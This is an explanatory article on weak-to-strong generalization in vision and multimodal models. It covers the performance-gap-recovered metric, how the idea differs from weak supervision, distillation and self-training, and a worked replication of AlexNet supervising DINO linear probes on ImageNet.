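# Weak-to-strong generalization in vision and multimodal models

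## What it means for a student model to surpass its supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable pretrained model learns a task from the flawed labels of a less capable supervisor and ends up better at the task than the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI named the phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted a way to study now how people might later train AI systems whose work is too difficult for any person to check. A small model that trains a large one is in roughly the position of those people, and the experiment is inexpensive to run. Burns and colleagues worked mostly with text, but the same question arises for models that classify photographs, outline objects, write captions, transcribe speech or read medical scans.

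### The set-up, with bird photographs

Suppose an ornithologist has named the species in each of a large set of bird photographs, and an experimenter divides the set into three batches. A small image classifier, the **weak supervisor**, trains on the first batch with the ornithologist's labels and then names the bird correctly in 60% of new photographs. The experimenter hides the ornithologist's labels for the second batch, and the weak supervisor labels it instead. About 40% of these **weak labels** are wrong. A larger model, the **strong student**, has already been pretrained on many images and now trains on the second batch with the weak labels as its targets. Training the student with an ordinary loss and no correction for errors in the weak labels is called naive training.

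A second copy of the larger model trains on the same photographs with the ornithologist's labels. The experimenter then scores all the models on the third batch, against the ornithologist's labels. The second copy's score is the **strong ceiling**, an estimate of how well the larger model can do when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues established this pattern of training runs, and later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows it.

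The batches have to be separate because a classifier usually does better on photographs it trained on, so its labels for the first batch would be unrealistically accurate. For the same reason, Burns and colleagues split each of their language datasets in half, kept related questions in the same half, and used weak labels only for the half the supervisor had not trained on. The ceiling is only for measurement. Anyone who had correct labels for the second batch would train on them, but nobody has them in the case that motivates the research.

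A weak label can be hard, giving a single answer such as "heron", or soft, giving probabilities such as 55% heron, 40% egret and 5% stork. Soft labels pass the supervisor's uncertainty on to the student. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language benchmarks and hard ones for chess, where the label was the move to which the supervisor gave the highest probability.

### Performance gap recovered

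The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A PGR of 100% means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. A PGR of zero means the student only matches its supervisor, as it would if it imitated the supervisor perfectly.

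A negative PGR means that the student did worse than the model that labelled its data. A student at 55% in the example would have a PGR of −25%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports students below their supervisors on 11 of 19 types of image corruption in ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar effects.

PGR can exceed 100% because the ceiling is only the measured score of one model after one kind of training. A student at 82% in the example would have a PGR of 110%. Chance variation between runs can produce such a figure when the student and ceiling scores are close. It could also arise because the supervisor gets some things right that the ceiling model gets wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much a student could gain this way, using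 12 pairs of language models on 15 text tasks. On average the supervisor scored 79.2%, the trained student 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%, a PGR of about 46%. A student that got right everything that either the supervisor or the ceiling model got right would have scored 89.2%, a PGR of about 140%. No student came near that score, but it shows that the ceiling can in principle be passed.

PGR has two weaknesses. When supervisor and ceiling are close, the denominator is small and the ratio becomes erratic. With a gap of two points, one extra point for the student moves the PGR by 50 percentage points. The open-source research group EleutherAI, which repeated the text experiments with public models, left out 4 of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all had near-perfect scores. The formula also ignores the student's zero-shot baseline, which is its score before it sees any weak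 labels. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. A student can therefore beat its supervisor even though the weak labels have harmed it, so the zero-shot baseline should be reported alongside the PGR.

### Copying the errors or drawing out what is already there

In naive training, the student minimizes its loss by reproducing the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, so it is not obvious that it should surpass the supervisor. If the small bird classifier labels egrets as herons in poor light, the larger model can learn the same rule and make the same mistakes. But if its pretrained features already separate egrets from herons in any light, the correctly labelled bright photographs are enough for it to link the name "egret" to the right features. It may then label the dim egrets correctly,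 even though its training labels called them herons. Burns and colleagues describe this as eliciting what the strong model already knows, meaning that the right answer can be recovered from its internal features. On this account, the labels mostly indicate which of the model's existing distinctions the task is about.

EleutherAI describes the weak labels and the student's pretraining as pulling towards different rules. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the true one, since the supervisor's rule fits all of them, but pretraining acts like a prior that favours the true rule. With a modest amount of training, the student can therefore still learn the true rule. With unlimited data, the labels should outweigh the prior, and Burns and colleagues expect the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly in that limit, giving a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

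In practice, the same student can both imitate its supervisor and draw on its own knowledge. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which can only happen if they share some errors. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, Goel and colleagues found that the student was correct 71.9% of the time. It must have drawn those answers from something other than the supervisor's answers to similar questions, probably its pretraining. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was correct 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the supervisor passes on knowledge in addition to eliciting what the student already knows. However, Burns and colleagues had converted these tasks into questions with two possible answers,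 so luck may account for a good part of the 42.2%.

Linear probes provide more direct evidence for elicitation. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen model's features, and its accuracy indicates how easily the answer can be read from those features. On a set of language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained probes with correct labels and got 72% accuracy on average, against 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the probes reached 78%, so training on partly wrong answers had made the right answers easier to read from the features. How much a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on the student's features and on the kind of error.

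### What happened with text

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested them on 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer). Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination, but the share of the gap they recovered varied widely.

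| Text task | PGR with naive training | As the student grows | What raised the PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | A confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the gap is small | Falls | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
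| Reward modelling | Roughly 10%; almost never above 20% | Stays poor | Extra training on the chat text without the preferences: 10 to 20 points |

The auxiliary confidence loss trains the student on a mix of the weak label and the student's own current prediction, converted to a yes or no. This reduces the penalty for disagreeing with the supervisor when the student is confident. For the largest students, the weight on their own predictions rose to 0.75. The method helped most when the supervisor was far weaker than the student, but with smaller students it did slightly worse than naive training.

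Long training was a problem throughout. In reward modelling with large gaps, the student's accuracy rose and then began to fall well before the end of its first pass through the data. The student was learning the supervisor's errors as a pattern rather than memorising particular examples, since it had not yet seen any of them twice. On the language benchmarks, stopping each run at its best point would have added about 15 points of PGR over the end of training. Finding that point requires correct labels, so this is a diagnosis rather than a usable method. The confidence loss reduced the harm from long training.

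The basic effect has held up well. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B and found gains on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye et al., 2025) also reports the effect on those three kinds of text task. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of EleutherAI's 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI notes that the loss also did little for models of about this size in the original results, so its result is weak evidence against the loss at larger scales.

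Overfitting to the supervisor also has some theoretical support for convolutional networks, which are common in vision. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a small convolutional network that learns from a simpler one on artificial data. When data is plentiful, the student corrects the supervisor's wrong labels early in training, but they observed that further training can then undo some of the gain.

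Learning preferences between chatbot replies has remained difficult. At Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on such a task and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. Nine AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 within five days. This score calls for caution because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues concede that the test set had in effect become a validation set. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another of the top methods improved the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which was within the noise. Low recovery on preferences is therefore not a fixed limit, but nobody has yet shown a remedy that transfers reliably from small models to large ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) still describes the gap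 between weakly supervised students and the ceiling as persistent.

### Why text alone cannot settle the question

If elicitation explains why students surpass their supervisors, the effect should depend on pretraining, and in language models it does. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) trained 154 snapshots of one language model and 317 of another, taken at different points in pretraining, on weak labels for harmlessness and helpfulness. The earliest snapshots failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones succeeded, and the improvement then levelled off. Linear probe accuracy predicted a snapshot's success better than pretraining loss did.

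Pretraining may help the student because the enormous amount of human writing used to train a language model already includes good examples of the task. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models' pretraining data contained questions much like those in their science benchmark, and it also contained records of chess games by fairly strong players. They call this pretraining leakage and warn that it could make their results too optimistic. Pretraining data cannot include human demonstrations of abilities beyond the human level, so a future system's superhuman abilities may be harder to draw out with weak labels.

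Images allow a cleaner test because vision models can learn without class names. In **self-supervised pretraining**, a model learns from pictures alone, for example by producing matching features for two different crops of the same photograph. If such a model is then trained on a weak classifier's labels and beats that classifier, the improvement cannot come from having seen the labelling task performed during pretraining. Burns and colleagues ran one small experiment like this, using the old image classifier AlexNet to supervise linear probes on self-supervised DINO models. The students recovered roughly half the gap.

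There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Yao and colleagues studied a simplified model in which the data varies most along one direction, $v$, and the correct answer depends on a direction $v_*$. "Pretraining" consists of finding $v$ from unlabelled examples, and the weak labels then decide which way along it the student should face before ordinary training begins. From a random start the student learns nothing useful, even with correct labels. If $v$ lies close enough to $v_*$, the supervisor is not too biased and the training steps are small enough, the student's expected squared distance from $v_*$ after $T$ steps is at most about

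$$a_T D_0 + (1-a_T)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

Here $D_0$ bounds the starting distance and $a_T$ shrinks during training, so the bound depends less and less on the starting point and more on the term in brackets. That term depends on the noise of the training steps (through the step size $\delta$ and a constant $G$), on the supervisor's bias $\phi$, and on $\mu$, which measures how strongly the task pulls the student towards the truth. Better pretraining starts the student in the right region, and the supervisor's bias limits how close to the truth it can then get. The formula alone does not prove that the student surpasses its supervisor, since that also requires the supervisor to be further from the truth. For the functions that Yao and colleagues worked out, the proof covers only starting points within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of $v_*$, although starts as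 far away as 50 degrees succeeded in their simulations. They also acknowledge that other theoretical work gets the effect without pretraining, under special assumptions.

In this argument, pretraining uses no correct labels. The argument requires only that the main structure of the unlabelled data align with the task, which is plausible for photographs of distinct objects but much less certain for a faint shadow on a chest X-ray. Leakage is still a problem for vision models pretrained on captioned images, because the captions name many of the things the models will later have to label.

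## Telling weak-to-strong generalization from weakly supervised learning, distillation and self-training

Vision researchers had been training models on imperfect labels, and on the outputs of other models, for years before Burns and colleagues named weak-to-strong generalization. Some of that earlier work comes close to the same experiment, and some of it only sounds similar. Four questions are usually enough to classify a given case:

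1. Who made the labels? In weak-to-strong generalization, the labeller is a model or person attempting the student's own task, and the labels are wrong wherever the labeller is wrong.
2. Is the student stronger than the labeller? The strong ceiling should be clearly above the labeller's score, and the student should owe its advantage to pretraining.
3. Did the student also train on correct labels for the task? If it did, its score cannot show what the weak labels achieved.
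4. Did the experimenters score the student and the labeller on the same test? Without both scores, nobody can say that the student surpassed the labeller.

Correct labels are easy to overlook because a student may have seen them during pretraining, alongside the weak labels, or in a final round of training. They can make a large difference. In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that a network taught by a weaker one scored 78.6% on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) when it also had the correct labels, and 73.3% without them.

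### Weakly supervised learning

In the phrase "weakly supervised learning", the word "weak" describes the labels. The labeller may be an expert. Zhou (2018), in *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, divides weak labels into three types:

- Incomplete labels cover only some of the training examples, as when an ornithologist has named the birds in a thousand photographs out of a million.
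- Inexact labels are coarser than the task requires. The tag "heron" tells a model that a photograph contains a heron, but a detector has to learn where to draw a box around it.
- Inaccurate labels are sometimes wrong, because the annotator was careless or tired or the picture was difficult.

Training a detector from image tags is a typical case of learning from inexact labels. One approach, multi-instance learning, treats each photograph as a bag of patches. At least one patch must show a heron if the photograph is tagged "heron", and none can if the photograph has no herons. By comparing many photographs, the model can learn which patches the tag refers to. Learning from tags is much harder than learning from boxes. In *Image-level labeled weakly supervised object detection*, a survey of such detectors, the best result on the COCO photographs is an average precision of 27.4%, on a measure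 that accepts loosely placed boxes. Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, reached 45.2% on a stricter measure with a different detector trained on hand-drawn boxes.

An object detector trained on image-level tags is not an example of weak-to-strong generalization, even if it works very well. The tags may all be correct, and the person who tagged an image "heron" never tried to draw a box around the bird, so the labeller has no detection score for the model to exceed.

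In their main experiment, Mahajan and colleagues at Facebook trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. These labels were both inexact and inaccurate. A hashtag such as #cat may describe the picture, but #repost does not, and people leave out much of what a picture shows, as *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) points out. Mahajan and colleagues then trained the networks again on ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs with class names assigned by hand. The best network classified 85.4% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 79.8% without the hashtags.

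That result shows that hashtags work well for pretraining, but it does not show a student surpassing its supervisor, because the networks finished their training on correct labels and nobody measured how accurately Instagram users would name ImageNet classes. Even the linear probe that Mahajan and colleagues trained on frozen hashtag features, which scored 83.6%, learned from ImageNet's correct labels. A network like theirs could serve as the strong student in a weak-to-strong experiment, but leakage would be a concern, because pretraining with about 1,500 hashtags chosen to match the ImageNet classes gave better ImageNet scores than pretraining with a general vocabulary of 17,000 on a similar number of photographs.

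Weak-to-strong generalization overlaps with learning from inaccurate labels, but the two differ mainly in the kind of error involved. Most of the theory that Zhou reviews assumes that labels are wrong at random. Mahajan and colleagues also tested random errors. Replacing 10% of the hashtags with others drawn at random lowered accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. Random errors largely cancel out over a billion pictures. A weak supervisor's errors, such as the dim egrets labelled as herons, follow a pattern and do not cancel. Robustness to random noise is therefore poor evidence that a student can overcome a weak supervisor's errors. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, found that earlier methods for estimating how many labels are wrong gave answers far from what they observed in weak-to-strong experiments. They attribute this to the methods'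 assumption that models or examples err independently.

Weak-to-strong generalization also overlaps somewhat with learning from incomplete labels. An experimenter with correct labels for one batch of photographs and none for a second could train the strong student directly on the first. Weak-to-strong experiments don't allow this because they simulate a case in which no such labels exist.

### Distillation and its reversal

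In distillation, a student network learns from the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to each class. Distillation is usually used to compress a large teacher into a small student that takes less compute to run. The usual explanation for why this works is that the probabilities contain information about which classes resemble each other.

If that were the whole explanation, a poor teacher should help little. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) tested this in two ways on CIFAR-100 in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*. First, they used small networks to teach larger ones. ResNet18 scored 75.87% when trained on correct labels alone and 77.28% when taught by MobileNetV2, which itself scored only 68.38%. Then they used badly trained teachers. After a single pass through the data, ResNet18 classified only 15.48% of the images correctly, yet as a teacher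 it raised MobileNetV2's score from 68.38% to 70.65%.

These students had correct labels for every picture. Yuan and colleagues trained them with the standard distillation loss

$$L_{\text{KD}} = (1-\alpha)\,H(q,p) + \alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(p^t_\tau,\,p_\tau)$$

where $q$ is the correct label, $p$ the student's probabilities and $p^t$ the teacher's. The first term, a cross-entropy, penalizes the student for departing from the correct label, and the second penalizes it for departing from the teacher. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, and the temperature $\tau$ flattens the probabilities, so that at a high temperature even a confident teacher spreads its probability widely.

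Yuan and colleagues compared this with label smoothing, an older technique that makes a network less overconfident by moving a little probability from the correct class to all the others:

$$L_{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,H(q,p) + \alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(u,\,p)$$

Here $u$ gives every class the same probability. With 100 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for the correct class falls from 1 to 0.901 and each wrong class gets 0.001. The distillation loss has the same form, with the teacher's probabilities in place of $u$, and a high temperature makes those probabilities nearly uniform. A bad teacher can therefore help for much the same reason that label smoothing does.

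To check this explanation, they built an artificial teacher with no information about which classes resemble each other. It gave 99% probability to the correct class and divided the rest equally among the others, and they then flattened these probabilities with a high temperature. MobileNetV2 gained 2.50 points from the artificial teacher, almost as much as the 2.67 points from a fully trained ResNet18. Ordinary label smoothing gave it only 0.94 points, so the amount and form of the smoothing matter too. With ResNet18 as the student, ordinary smoothing did about as well as a real teacher. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, conclude that distillation is worth doing only if it helps the student more than label smoothing does, since label smoothing needs no teacher.

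Liu and Alahi describe reversed distillation as an earlier study of weak-to-strong generalization. Both use a weaker network to teach a stronger one, but the evidence is different. Without distillation, ResNet18 already scored 7.5 points higher than MobileNetV2. Treating that ResNet18 score as the ceiling would give a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 119%, but we could learn almost nothing from that figure about learning from weak labels alone.

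Reversed distillation suggests that part of a student's gain in weak-to-strong experiments with soft labels might come from the smoothing effect of the probabilities. Repeating the experiment with hard labels removes that possibility. Liu and Alahi find it particularly striking that students can surpass their supervisors with hard labels too.

### Self-training and Noisy Student

Self-training starts with a model that has learned from correct labels and uses its predictions on unlabelled pictures, known as pseudo-labels, to train another model. In the version closest to weak-to-strong generalization, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, proceeded as follows:

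1. They trained a teacher on ImageNet with its correct labels.
2. The teacher assigned class probabilities to photographs from a collection of about 300 million, whose existing labels they ignored. They dropped photographs with low-confidence predictions and evened out the classes, leaving 130 million training images, of which 81 million were distinct.
3. They trained a student at least as large as the teacher on the ImageNet photographs and the pseudo-labelled ones together. They distorted the student's pictures at random and switched off random parts of its network during training. The teacher had labelled undistorted pictures with its whole network working.
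4. They made the student the new teacher and repeated the process.

The first teacher, EfficientNet-B7, scored 85.0%. Its student, the larger EfficientNet-L2, scored 87.6%, and two more rounds raised this to 88.1% and then 88.4%, a record at the time and two points above the best network pretrained on Instagram hashtags. EfficientNet-L2 trained only on ImageNet's labels scored 85.5%, so little of the improvement came from the larger network alone. The difference was greater on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, where L2's score rose from 49.6% to 83.7%.

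Without the noise, a student that reproduced its teacher's probabilities would have nothing left to learn from them. When the student has to give the same answer for a distorted photograph that the teacher gave for the clean one, it must rely on features that survive the distortion. Xie and colleagues tested this with an EfficientNet-B5 that scored 84.0% when trained on labelled data alone. Self-training with noise raised its score to 85.1%, but without noise on the pseudo-labelled photographs it reached only 84.3%. When they used 1.3 million unlabelled photographs instead of 130 million, self-training without that noise gave no improvement.

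In Noisy Student, a forerunner of weak-to-strong generalization, a smaller model labels data for a larger one, which then scores higher. Speech researchers later adopted the same method. However, the students in Noisy Student also trained on correct labels throughout, and they did not start with the broad pretraining that gives a strong student its advantage. In one comparison, an EfficientNet-B0 that scored 77.3% labeled data for the larger B1, which then scored 79.5%. B1 scored 79.2% with correct labels alone, so the pseudo-labels added only 0.3 points.

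Xie and colleagues also trained an EfficientNet-B0 on pseudo-labels alone. It scored 72.6%, almost five points below the same network trained on ImageNet's labels. The researchers suspect that the unlabelled photographs differed too much from ImageNet. The student had neither correct labels nor strong pretraining to help make up for that difference.

### Weak-to-strong consistency

A search for "weak-to-strong" in computer vision also turns up work on "weak-to-strong consistency", an unrelated idea in which "weak" and "strong" describe how heavily a program has altered a picture. The best-known example is *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), a method for learning from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. It makes two copies of each unlabelled picture, alters one slightly by flipping or shifting it, and distorts the other heavily. The model classifies the lightly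 altered copy. If it gives one class a probability of at least 95%, that class becomes a pseudo-label, and the same model trains to predict it for the heavily altered copy. The model also trains on the correctly labelled pictures.

Sohn and colleagues report that FixMatch reaches 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with only 250 correct labels, and 88.61% with 40. But the labeller and the student are the same network at the same point in training, so neither is weaker than the other.

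UniMatch applies the idea to segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Consistency in Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2022) compared it with their own version of FixMatch on COCO. UniMatch scored 31.9 against 26.8 with the fewest labelled pictures and 49.8 against 47.5 with the most. These scores compare two training methods, not a student with a weaker supervisor. The same is true of comparisons between UniMatch and its successor, *UniMatch V2* (2024). FixMatch's heavy distortion resembles Noisy Student in that both make the student match a label that came from an easier view of the picture. A weak-to-strong experiment could use this distortion as a training technique, but using it does not make an experiment weak-to-strong.

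### The cases compared

The small experiment by Burns and colleagues, which trained linear probes on DINO features using labels from AlexNet, is the only case below that meets the criteria for weak-to-strong generalization.

| Case | Who made the labels? | Is the student stronger? | Correct labels in the student's training? | Student scored against the labeller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet supervising DINO probes | A weaker classifier | Yes, through self-supervised pretraining | No | Yes |
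| Detector trained from image tags | Usually people | No common task on which to compare them | Tags can be correct, but there are no boxes | No |
| Hashtag pretraining | Instagram users | Unknown | Yes, after the hashtags | No |
| Ordinary distillation | A larger network | No | Usually | Often, but the aim is to approach the teacher |
| Reversed distillation | A smaller or badly trained network | Yes, before the teaching begins | Yes, for every picture | Both scores are known, but the student starts ahead |
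| Noisy Student | An equal or smaller network | Equal or larger, without broad pretraining | Yes, alongside the pseudo-labels | Yes |
| FixMatch and UniMatch | The student itself | No, they are the same network | Yes, for some pictures | No |

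## Running the ImageNet experiment with AlexNet as supervisor

Anyone can repeat the DINO experiment by Burns and colleagues because its models and photographs are public. The experiment is small enough that every design choice is easy to check, and some of those choices change the result considerably.

### The procedure

The weak supervisor is AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes from about 1.3 million correctly labelled training photographs. The strong students are two networks pretrained with DINO, a self-supervised method. One is a ResNet-50, a newer convolutional network. The other is a ViT-B/8, a vision transformer that reads a picture as patches of 8 by 8 pixels. ImageNet also has 50,000 validation photographs that AlexNet did not train on. Burns and colleagues used them as follows:

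1. AlexNet labelled the validation photographs.
2. Each DINO network, with its weights frozen, turned every photograph into a list of numbers, its features.
3. For each network, they trained a linear probe on the features of 40,000 photographs, with AlexNet's labels as targets. They used the Adam optimizer with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, for 20 passes through the data (epochs) with ResNet-50 and 5 with ViT-B/8.
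4. They trained another probe on correct labels to get the strong ceiling.
5. They scored the probes on the other 10,000 photographs, against the correct labels.

If $z$ is the list of features for a photograph, the probe's probabilities for the 1,000 classes are

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

and training changes only $W$ and $b$. An untrained probe guesses correctly about once in a thousand photographs, so the zero-shot baseline is close to 0.1%.

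### The results

| Student | AlexNet | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

About 17,000 of the 40,000 training labels were wrong, and both students still beat the network that supplied them. The two PGRs come from

$$\frac{60.7-56.6}{63.7-56.6}=\frac{4.1}{7.1}\approx 58\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{64.2-56.6}{74.9-56.6}=\frac{7.6}{18.3}\approx 41.5\%$$

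ViT-B/8 gained almost twice as many points as ResNet-50 but recovered a smaller share of its gap, because its ceiling is much higher. ViT-B/8 beats ResNet-50 by 11.2 points when both are trained on correct labels, but by only 3.5 points, less than a third of that lead, when both are trained on AlexNet's labels. It would have needed about 67.2% accuracy to match ResNet-50's PGR. One likely reason it fell short is that the photographs only ViT-B/8 can classify tend to be difficult for AlexNet, whose labels for similar photographs are then often wrong in the same way.

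The better model can therefore have a lower PGR. ViT-B/8 had a lower PGR than ResNet-50, but it is the better choice because it did about as well when trained on AlexNet's labels as ResNet-50 did when trained on correct ones.

### A checklist for the split

1. The supervisor should label photographs it has not trained on, and near-duplicates, such as several pictures of the same bird, belong in the same part of the split. Otherwise AlexNet's score on new photographs would understate the quality of the student's labels, and some of the student's apparent gain would really be AlexNet's.

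2. The ceiling should come from the same photographs as the student, with the same training settings. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), DINO's ViT-B/8 reaches 80.1% on ImageNet with a trained linear layer. That is the usual benchmark figure, and it relies on the full training set, about 30 times as many labelled photographs. Using it as the ceiling would lower the student's PGR from 41.5% to 32%, and the difference would have nothing to do with AlexNet's mistakes.

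3. The test photographs should play no part in training or in choosing settings. This is harder to guarantee than it looks. *DINOv2* (2023), which describes DINO's successor, notes that researchers developed most self-supervised methods using ImageNet validation scores to find faults. DINO's features contain no class names, but if its designers did the same, correct labels for these very photographs influenced the design.

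4. All the models should face the same test photographs. In the code that Burns and colleagues released, AlexNet's 56.6% is its average over all 50,000 validation photographs, while the students' scores come from 10,000. If those 10,000 happened to be half a point easier for AlexNet than the full set, its score on them would be 57.1%, and ResNet-50's PGR would fall to about 55%.

5. The experimenter should decide when to stop training without looking at correct labels. The released code prints the student's true accuracy after every epoch, which makes it tempting to report the best one, though the code itself uses the last. Burns and colleagues do not explain why they chose 20 epochs for one student and 5 for the other. For linear probes on text they stopped according to agreement with the weak labels on held-out examples, which requires no correct labels. However, agreement can go on rising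 while the student overfits to its supervisor.

Even careful experimenters look at the correct labels while developing a method. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they did this many times. As a safeguard in their text experiments, they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. A vision researcher could similarly set aside a dataset and a student model.

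The data split in the AlexNet experiment also favours the student. In the text experiments, the supervisor and the ceiling model each trained on half of the labelled data, whereas AlexNet trained on about 1.3 million correct labels and the ceiling probes on 40,000. More labels would have raised the ceiling, judging by the 80.1% figure, so the published PGRs are probably higher than they would have been with a more even split.

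### How much could be chance?

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ test photographs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The ResNet-50 student's standard error is 0.49 percentage points, so its true accuracy is probably within about one point of 60.7%. AlexNet's standard error, over 50,000 photographs, is 0.22 points. Gains of 4.1 and 7.6 points are far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test photographs.

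The PGRs are much less certain. If the ResNet-50 student's score were one point too high, its true PGR would be 44% instead of 58%. The same error in the ViT-B/8 student's score would lower its PGR only from 41.5% to 36%, because its gap is wider. If the errors in the three scores are independent, the PGR's standard error is roughly 8 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 3 for ViT-B/8.

Those are rough figures, and probably too large, since a difficult set of test photographs lowers all three scores together. To account for this, the experimenter can use a bootstrap, which means drawing 10,000 photographs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculating all three scores and the PGR on them, and doing this about a thousand times. The spread of the resulting PGRs gives the uncertainty due to the test photographs.

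To measure how much the result depends on the train-test split or the probe's random initialization, the experimenter has to repeat the whole experiment with different splits and seeds, because a bootstrap doesn't measure either effect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* does part of this by reporting the mean and standard deviation of AlexNet's score over five random splits of the validation set.

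### The public code and later runs

Burns and colleagues released their code with results from running it, which differ from the paper's. AlexNet again scored 56.6%. The ResNet-50 student scored 61.9% against a ceiling of 64.5%, and the ViT-B/8 student scored 66.6% against 74.0%. The PGRs are about 67% and 57%, respectively. ViT-B/8 recovered 16 percentage points more of its gap than in the paper.

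Differences in training are a more plausible cause of the ViT-B/8 result than an easier set of test photographs, which should have raised both the student and the ceiling. The student rose by 2.4 points, but the ceiling fell by 0.9. The code trains the probes in batches of 100, whereas the paper gives 128. The code also gradually lowers the learning rate from 0.001 towards zero and trains the student on AlexNet's full set of probabilities. The paper does not specify a learning-rate schedule for this experiment or whether the labels were hard or soft. Burns and colleagues warn that the code as a whole does not use exactly the paper's settings.

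I would trust the pattern more than either pair of PGRs.

In both versions, ViT-B/8 gained more points than ResNet-50 but recovered a smaller share of its gap. The code's default of 10 epochs matches neither student's published setting, so anyone who runs the code should set the number by hand.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, repeated the experiment with the same supervisor and the same two students, averaging over 10 training runs. They wanted to test a prediction about how much a student should gain. Picture all the answers a probe could give as a region, with the correct answers inside it and AlexNet's outside. If the region has no dents or holes, then moving from AlexNet's answers to the nearest point of the region also brings the student closer to the correct ones. For a student trained in this way,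 they prove that on average

$$H(g,f_w) - H(g,f_s) \;\ge\; D_{\text{KL}}(f_s,f_w) - O\!\left(\sqrt{c/k}\right)$$

Here $g$ stands for the correct probabilities, $f_w$ for the supervisor's and $f_s$ for the student's. The left side is the student's gain, measured as a reduction in cross-entropy loss. The first term on the right is the misfit, or how far the student ends up from its supervisor, so a student that disagrees more with its supervisor should gain more. The last term allows for error, where $c$ is the number of classes and $k$ is the number of linear classifiers the student averages. The student needs to average several classifiers because the possible predictions of a single one do not form a convex set.

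Unlike Burns and colleagues, they used a weighted average of 100 linear classifiers as the student and a loss that measured the divergence in the opposite direction, with the student's probabilities first. As predicted, the student that disagreed more with AlexNet had the lower loss and the higher accuracy on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

However, the size of the gain did not match the theory, as it was consistently smaller than the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this largely to the assumption that a probe can represent the correct answers exactly. Even probes trained on correct labels make mistakes, so this assumption does not hold. With 1,000 classes and 100 classifiers, $\sqrt{c/k}$ is about 3.2, so the inequality also guarantees very little on ImageNet.

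Mulgund and Pabbaraju also point out that their ViT-B/8 student beat the published 64.2%. This is weak evidence for their loss function, because the released code reached 66.6% with an ordinary loss. They leave a proper comparison of the two methods to future work.

Liu and Alahi used a newer student, which their paper describes as a DINO transformer with a ceiling of 74%. However, the model's name and the credits in their released code, *Co-Supervised Learning in Visual Recognition*, point to a small transformer from the DINOv2 family. For the supervisor, they retrained the final layers of an AlexNet, and the released scripts save it after only 1,000 training steps. The scripts use hard labels by default and train for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001. The student still surpassed its supervisor, though its PGR fell as the supervisor got worse.

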